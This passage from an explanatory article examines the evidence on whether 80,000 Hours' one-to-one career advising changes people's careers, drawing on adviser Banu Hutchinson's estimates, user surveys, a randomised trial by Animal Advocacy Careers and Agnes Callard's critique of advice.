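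Some people in the field think funders and employers are more responsible than applicants for how hard it is to enter. They complain that tens of millions of dollars go to fellowships and training programmes, while far less goes to creating jobs for the people who finish them. Professionals with decades of experience also report that moving into the field is hard. If these critics are right, encouraging another graduate to train mostly adds to the competition for jobs.

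That is a bigger problem for Banu's advice to look for junior roles than for her advice to people in mid-career. She was thinking of policy and operations in general when she told consultants that they underestimated their skills. A consultant or senior software engineer who has managed a team may have the experience employers lack most, if they also learn enough about AI safety to judge the work.

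## Whether one-to-one advice changes careers

Banu thought a call rarely sent anyone in a completely new direction. The people she advised were mostly capable, altruistic and inclined to act, so they would probably have come across the same ideas anyway. She told 80,000 Hours that advising more often got someone into an impactful job sooner, perhaps by four or five years.

Helping someone enter the field sooner can add years of work. If a call gets Ines into AI policy at 29, and she would have moved at 33 without it, she does four extra years of work. In expectation, that equals a 10% chance of creating a forty-year career that would not otherwise have happened.

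Some people did change their career plans completely. Hutchinson advised a student called Sophie who, according to Banu, had always wanted to be a surgeon, as her family and friends all expected. Sophie switched to preventing pandemics. She helped found 1Day Sooner, which lobbied for trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines, and moved abroad for a master's degree in health security. Her advice call was only one cause. She had also read a lot of 80,000 Hours' material on pandemics, and Banu thought funding from Open Philanthropy was "quite pivotal".

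### A job she had ruled out

Hutchinson divided the help into three kinds: talking through a plan, encouragement, and concrete benefits such as introductions and reading. She thought the concrete benefits probably did the most good.

Banu was surprised by how much difference it made to suggest a specific job. People sometimes applied for a vacancy they had already seen and passed over, just because someone told them they would be good at it. In an example she gave 80,000 Hours, a policy organisation was hiring for an operations strategy role, and Banu recommended a few people to the hiring manager. One of them had seen the advertisement and decided she wasn't qualified. She applied after the manager wrote to tell her that 80,000 Hours thought she would be an excellent fit, and she turned out to be the best candidate and got the job.

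Banu's influence is unusually clear here because the woman had already decided not to apply. It is harder to say how much good it did, because the organisation would presumably have hired its second choice otherwise. The organisation therefore gained only the difference between the two candidates, and the woman gave up whatever she would have done instead.

Hutchinson thought many people underestimated themselves in this way. Michael, an Australian law student, was mostly considering jobs that would build his skills when she pushed him to apply for ones that would do good immediately. He became a researcher at Giving What We Can.

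Banu regularly matched people with jobs through short candidate searches she called "mini hunts". Most were for advertised jobs, but employers occasionally asked about roles they had not made public. 80,000 Hours had run a full headhunting service from 2018 until January 2021, then paused it, partly because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective. Banu thought her smaller version kept much of the value and took little of her time.

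The organisation restarted the full service in 2023 under the name "sourcing". In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported 491 searches and 24 known hires that the searches had helped bring about, or about one hire for every 20 searches. A search used to take two to five hours, or 40 to 100 hours of staff time per known hire. The staff time per hire may now be much lower. The team carried out 100 of the searches in the second quarter of 2025 alone, more than twice its previous quarterly record, and many of these had little time to lead to a hire. Language models have also cut the human work to as little as five minutes per search, but 80,000 Hours was still unsure how the automated lists compared with those its staff used to make.

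### Counting the years gained

A "plan change" is 80,000 Hours' term for a career shift that its services helped to cause. In 2020, its programmes aimed to increase the number of plan changes (80,000 Hours, 2020). The organisation compares plan changes using discounted impact-adjusted peak years, or DIPYs. One DIPY is a year of important, high-quality work by someone at their most productive, and the organisation treats it as roughly equal to a year of its own staff's work. An adviser therefore has to produce more than one DIPY a year to be worth the time.

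Banu's best estimate was four to five DIPYs per adviser-year. She said it could be wrong by a factor of ten, and the team tried not to put too much weight on it.

| If the estimate is | DIPYs per adviser-year | Return on a year of advising |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 0.4 to 0.5 | Less than half of what went in |
| Right | 4 to 5 | Four or five times what went in |
| Ten times too low | 40 to 50 | Forty or fifty times what went in |

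Depending on where in the range the true value falls, 80,000 Hours should either close the service or expand it as fast as it can. A four- or fivefold error would wipe out the benefit.

It is hard to decide how much credit 80,000 Hours should take for a career change. People often said there was a 90% chance that they would be doing something else if it weren't for 80,000 Hours. Evaluators typically cut this to about 30%, so for ten such people they would count three career changes instead of nine. The cut is sensible, because people tend to be generous when they talk to an organisation that has helped them, and they find it hard to imagine how else they might have ended up in the same job. But 30% is also a guess, and if the right number is 10% and the evaluators were equally generous in every case, the estimate falls to about 1.5 DIPYs, only just above break-even.

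Any count of recent plan changes, however, is probably too low, because careers change slowly. In 2020 the team discovered many plan changes from 2017 that it had not known about. The person who ran the organisation's impact evaluation until late 2022 has also said that ratings varied between raters, and even when the same person rated a case twice.

The estimate also depends heavily on how much good each new job does. Someone who doubts that AI threatens humanity's survival would give much less credit for a move into AI safety, and someone who thinks safety researchers mostly help AI companies go faster might count the move as harmful. Banu's doubts in 2023 would presumably have lowered her estimate.

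The estimate also mostly reflects advising by people other than Banu. 80,000 Hours last did the case studies behind it in 2020, the year she joined, so few of her calls could have led to a career change by then.

### What callers reported

Of the people who filled in a feedback form after a call, 70% scored it six or seven out of seven for usefulness. The advisers were slightly more positive and rated about 80% of calls as probably worth having. Neither number measures whether anyone's career changed, since someone can enjoy a call and then do what they had already planned.

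A 2020 survey of 80,000 Hours' users drew replies from 175 of the more than 800 people the team had ever advised, or about 22%. About half of them said that advising had been important in taking a job or changing career, and 26% called it the most important of 80,000 Hours' services for the change. Banu also classified the comments. About half of the respondents were positive about their call or had ticked the box saying it was important, but 37% did not mention it.

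Banu warned that people whose careers had changed were more likely to reply. The most pessimistic assumption is that advising helped none of those who didn't reply.

| Answer | Share of the 175 who replied | Number of people | Share of all 800 if it helped nobody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising was important to a job or career change | About 50% | 88 | 11% |
| Advising was the most important service | 26% | 46 | 6% |

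The true figure for the first row is probably between 11% and 50%. Even 11% would be a good result for a conversation of at most an hour, if "important" meant that the call caused the change. If it did so in only 30% of those 88 cases, that would be about 26 people, or 3% of everyone advised. But if each of them did four extra years of work as a result, a hundred calls would still add about 13 years, and Banu held nearly four hundred calls in 2021 alone. Advising can therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't change most people's careers, provided that the few people whose careers it does change go on to do valuable work.

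### Evaluations since then

80,000 Hours has since published five years of figures for the service. The third column of numbers below comes from dividing calls by applications.

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications | Average usefulness out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 | 5.91 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 | 5.98 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 | 5.88 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 | 5.91 |
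| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 | 6.03 |

The team comfortably beat its target of 1,200 calls for 2022. On these figures, calls grew fivefold between 2020 and 2022. 80,000 Hours had earlier reported a threefold rise, but it says that changes in tracking altered some of its older numbers. Callers' ratings barely changed over this period, which supports the feedback result that Banu cited.

The DIPY estimate has much less support. The review that runs to mid-2025 gives no new figure. In the previous review, the organisation guessed that its impact per staff member was still falling as it grew, so it is not safe to assume that each adviser added since 2020 has produced four or five DIPYs a year.

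Later surveys mostly cover 80,000 Hours as a whole. In its 2022 user survey, about half of the 2,138 respondents said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and 26 said it had reduced their impact. The organisation counted 266 people who had taken a different job or course and who put the chance that 80,000 Hours had caused the change at 30% or more. These people most often named the website as the most important service. In the 2024 survey of the effective altruism movement, 34% of respondents listed 80,000 Hours among the biggest influences on their ability to do good, second only to personal connections. But people who found the advice useless, or left the movement, were unlikely to answer.

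The best test of this kind of advising comes from another charity, Animal Advocacy Careers (2021), which gave one-hour calls, similar in style to those at 80,000 Hours, to people who wanted to help animals. It randomly invited 68 of its 134 applicants to a call and turned the other 66 away. Of those invited, 62 had a call. Six months later it surveyed both groups. The share of people who had found a new role that they thought would help them do more for animals was about 10 percentage points higher in the invited group, which would be about seven people if everyone had replied. The invited group also rated their expected impact slightly higher. The difference in career plans was not statistically significant, and attitudes, including views on which causes matter most, did not clearly change.

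Many people did not answer the second survey, and more of them came from the group that had been refused. The comparison is misleading if the people who did answer were the more successful ones in one group but not in the other. The research organisation Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data and found effects of a similar size, but none was statistically significant. The charity also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn, which avoids the problem of missing replies, and found promising results there too. These results make it more plausible that calls help some people, but the trial was too small to show how many, and it involved different advisers and a different cause. 80,000 Hours already turns most people away, so it could run a larger version by choosing at random among its borderline applicants.

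### Callard's case against advice

The philosopher Agnes Callard doubts that this sort of help can work unless the adviser knows the person well. In *Against Advice*, she separates instructions from coaching. Instructions, such as directions to the library, help you get something you already want and are the same for everyone. Coaching changes what you value and how you see an activity, so the coach needs time to learn your particular strengths and weaknesses. She uses "advice" to mean an attempt to give people the benefits of coaching in the form of instructions, and she thinks the result is nearly always empty. Her example is the novelist Margaret Atwood, who told aspiring writers in an interview to write every day, though she had admitted that she didn't do so herself.

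Wiblin thought the criticism applied more to his podcast than to the advisers, who had read each person's application and could tailor their advice. Hutchinson was less sure that the advisers knew people well enough to do that. She compared the job to giving directions to someone who asks where to find a pretty cathedral. She then qualified this, saying that an adviser who has read someone's CV and talks to many employers can tell that person which jobs are realistic, especially if the person is young. She had also considered spending about 20 hours on each person, which is closer to coaching, but decided that the later hours would probably add less than the first and that people would do better with a mentor who knew them.

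Banu agreed that advisers rarely gave people specific steps, but defended her ladder of cheap tests as an exception. She also thought long interviews about one person's career were useful because listeners could take whatever lessons applied to them. Callard would partly agree. She believes readers can learn from novelists they have never met, and says one image from Atwood's *Cat's Eye* has stayed with her for almost thirty years, but she warns against using anyone's life as a template.

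Callard's objection is weak in the case of the operations hire, who did not need to change her values. She needed to know that she was a good candidate, and someone who had seen both her record and the vacancy could tell her that in one sentence. That is close to an instruction, as are introductions and reading lists. The objection is much stronger against the part of the call about cause prioritisation, which Banu had been trying to expand. Half an hour with a stranger is very little time to change what someone thinks is worth working on, and the animal advocacy trial found no clear effect on attitudes, which fits Callard's view. But many of the trial's applicants already knew effective altruism well, so they may have had little left to change their minds about.

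### People who are turned away

Hutchinson worried about applicants who took a refusal as a judgement on how much good they could ever do. The team did not mean it that way, since an adviser might accept someone simply because the adviser happened to know another person planning a similar project. To soften the effect, the team introduced some of the rejected applicants to others in the community who could talk to them.

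The number of refusals has grown a lot since then. In 2024 there were about 8,100 more applications than calls. If advising was important to 11% of that year's callers, it helped about 145 people. If being refused discouraged 2% of the applicants who didn't get a call, it discouraged about 160 people, counting each application as one person. The 2% is invented, and losing confidence may matter much less than getting a new job, but the harm could be large enough that any estimate of the service's impact should include it. The feedback forms can't measure this harm because only people who had a call fill them in.

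Discouragement in the comparison group may also explain some of the difference between the two groups in the animal advocacy trial. Everyone in the comparison group had applied for a call and received an email apologising that they could not have one.
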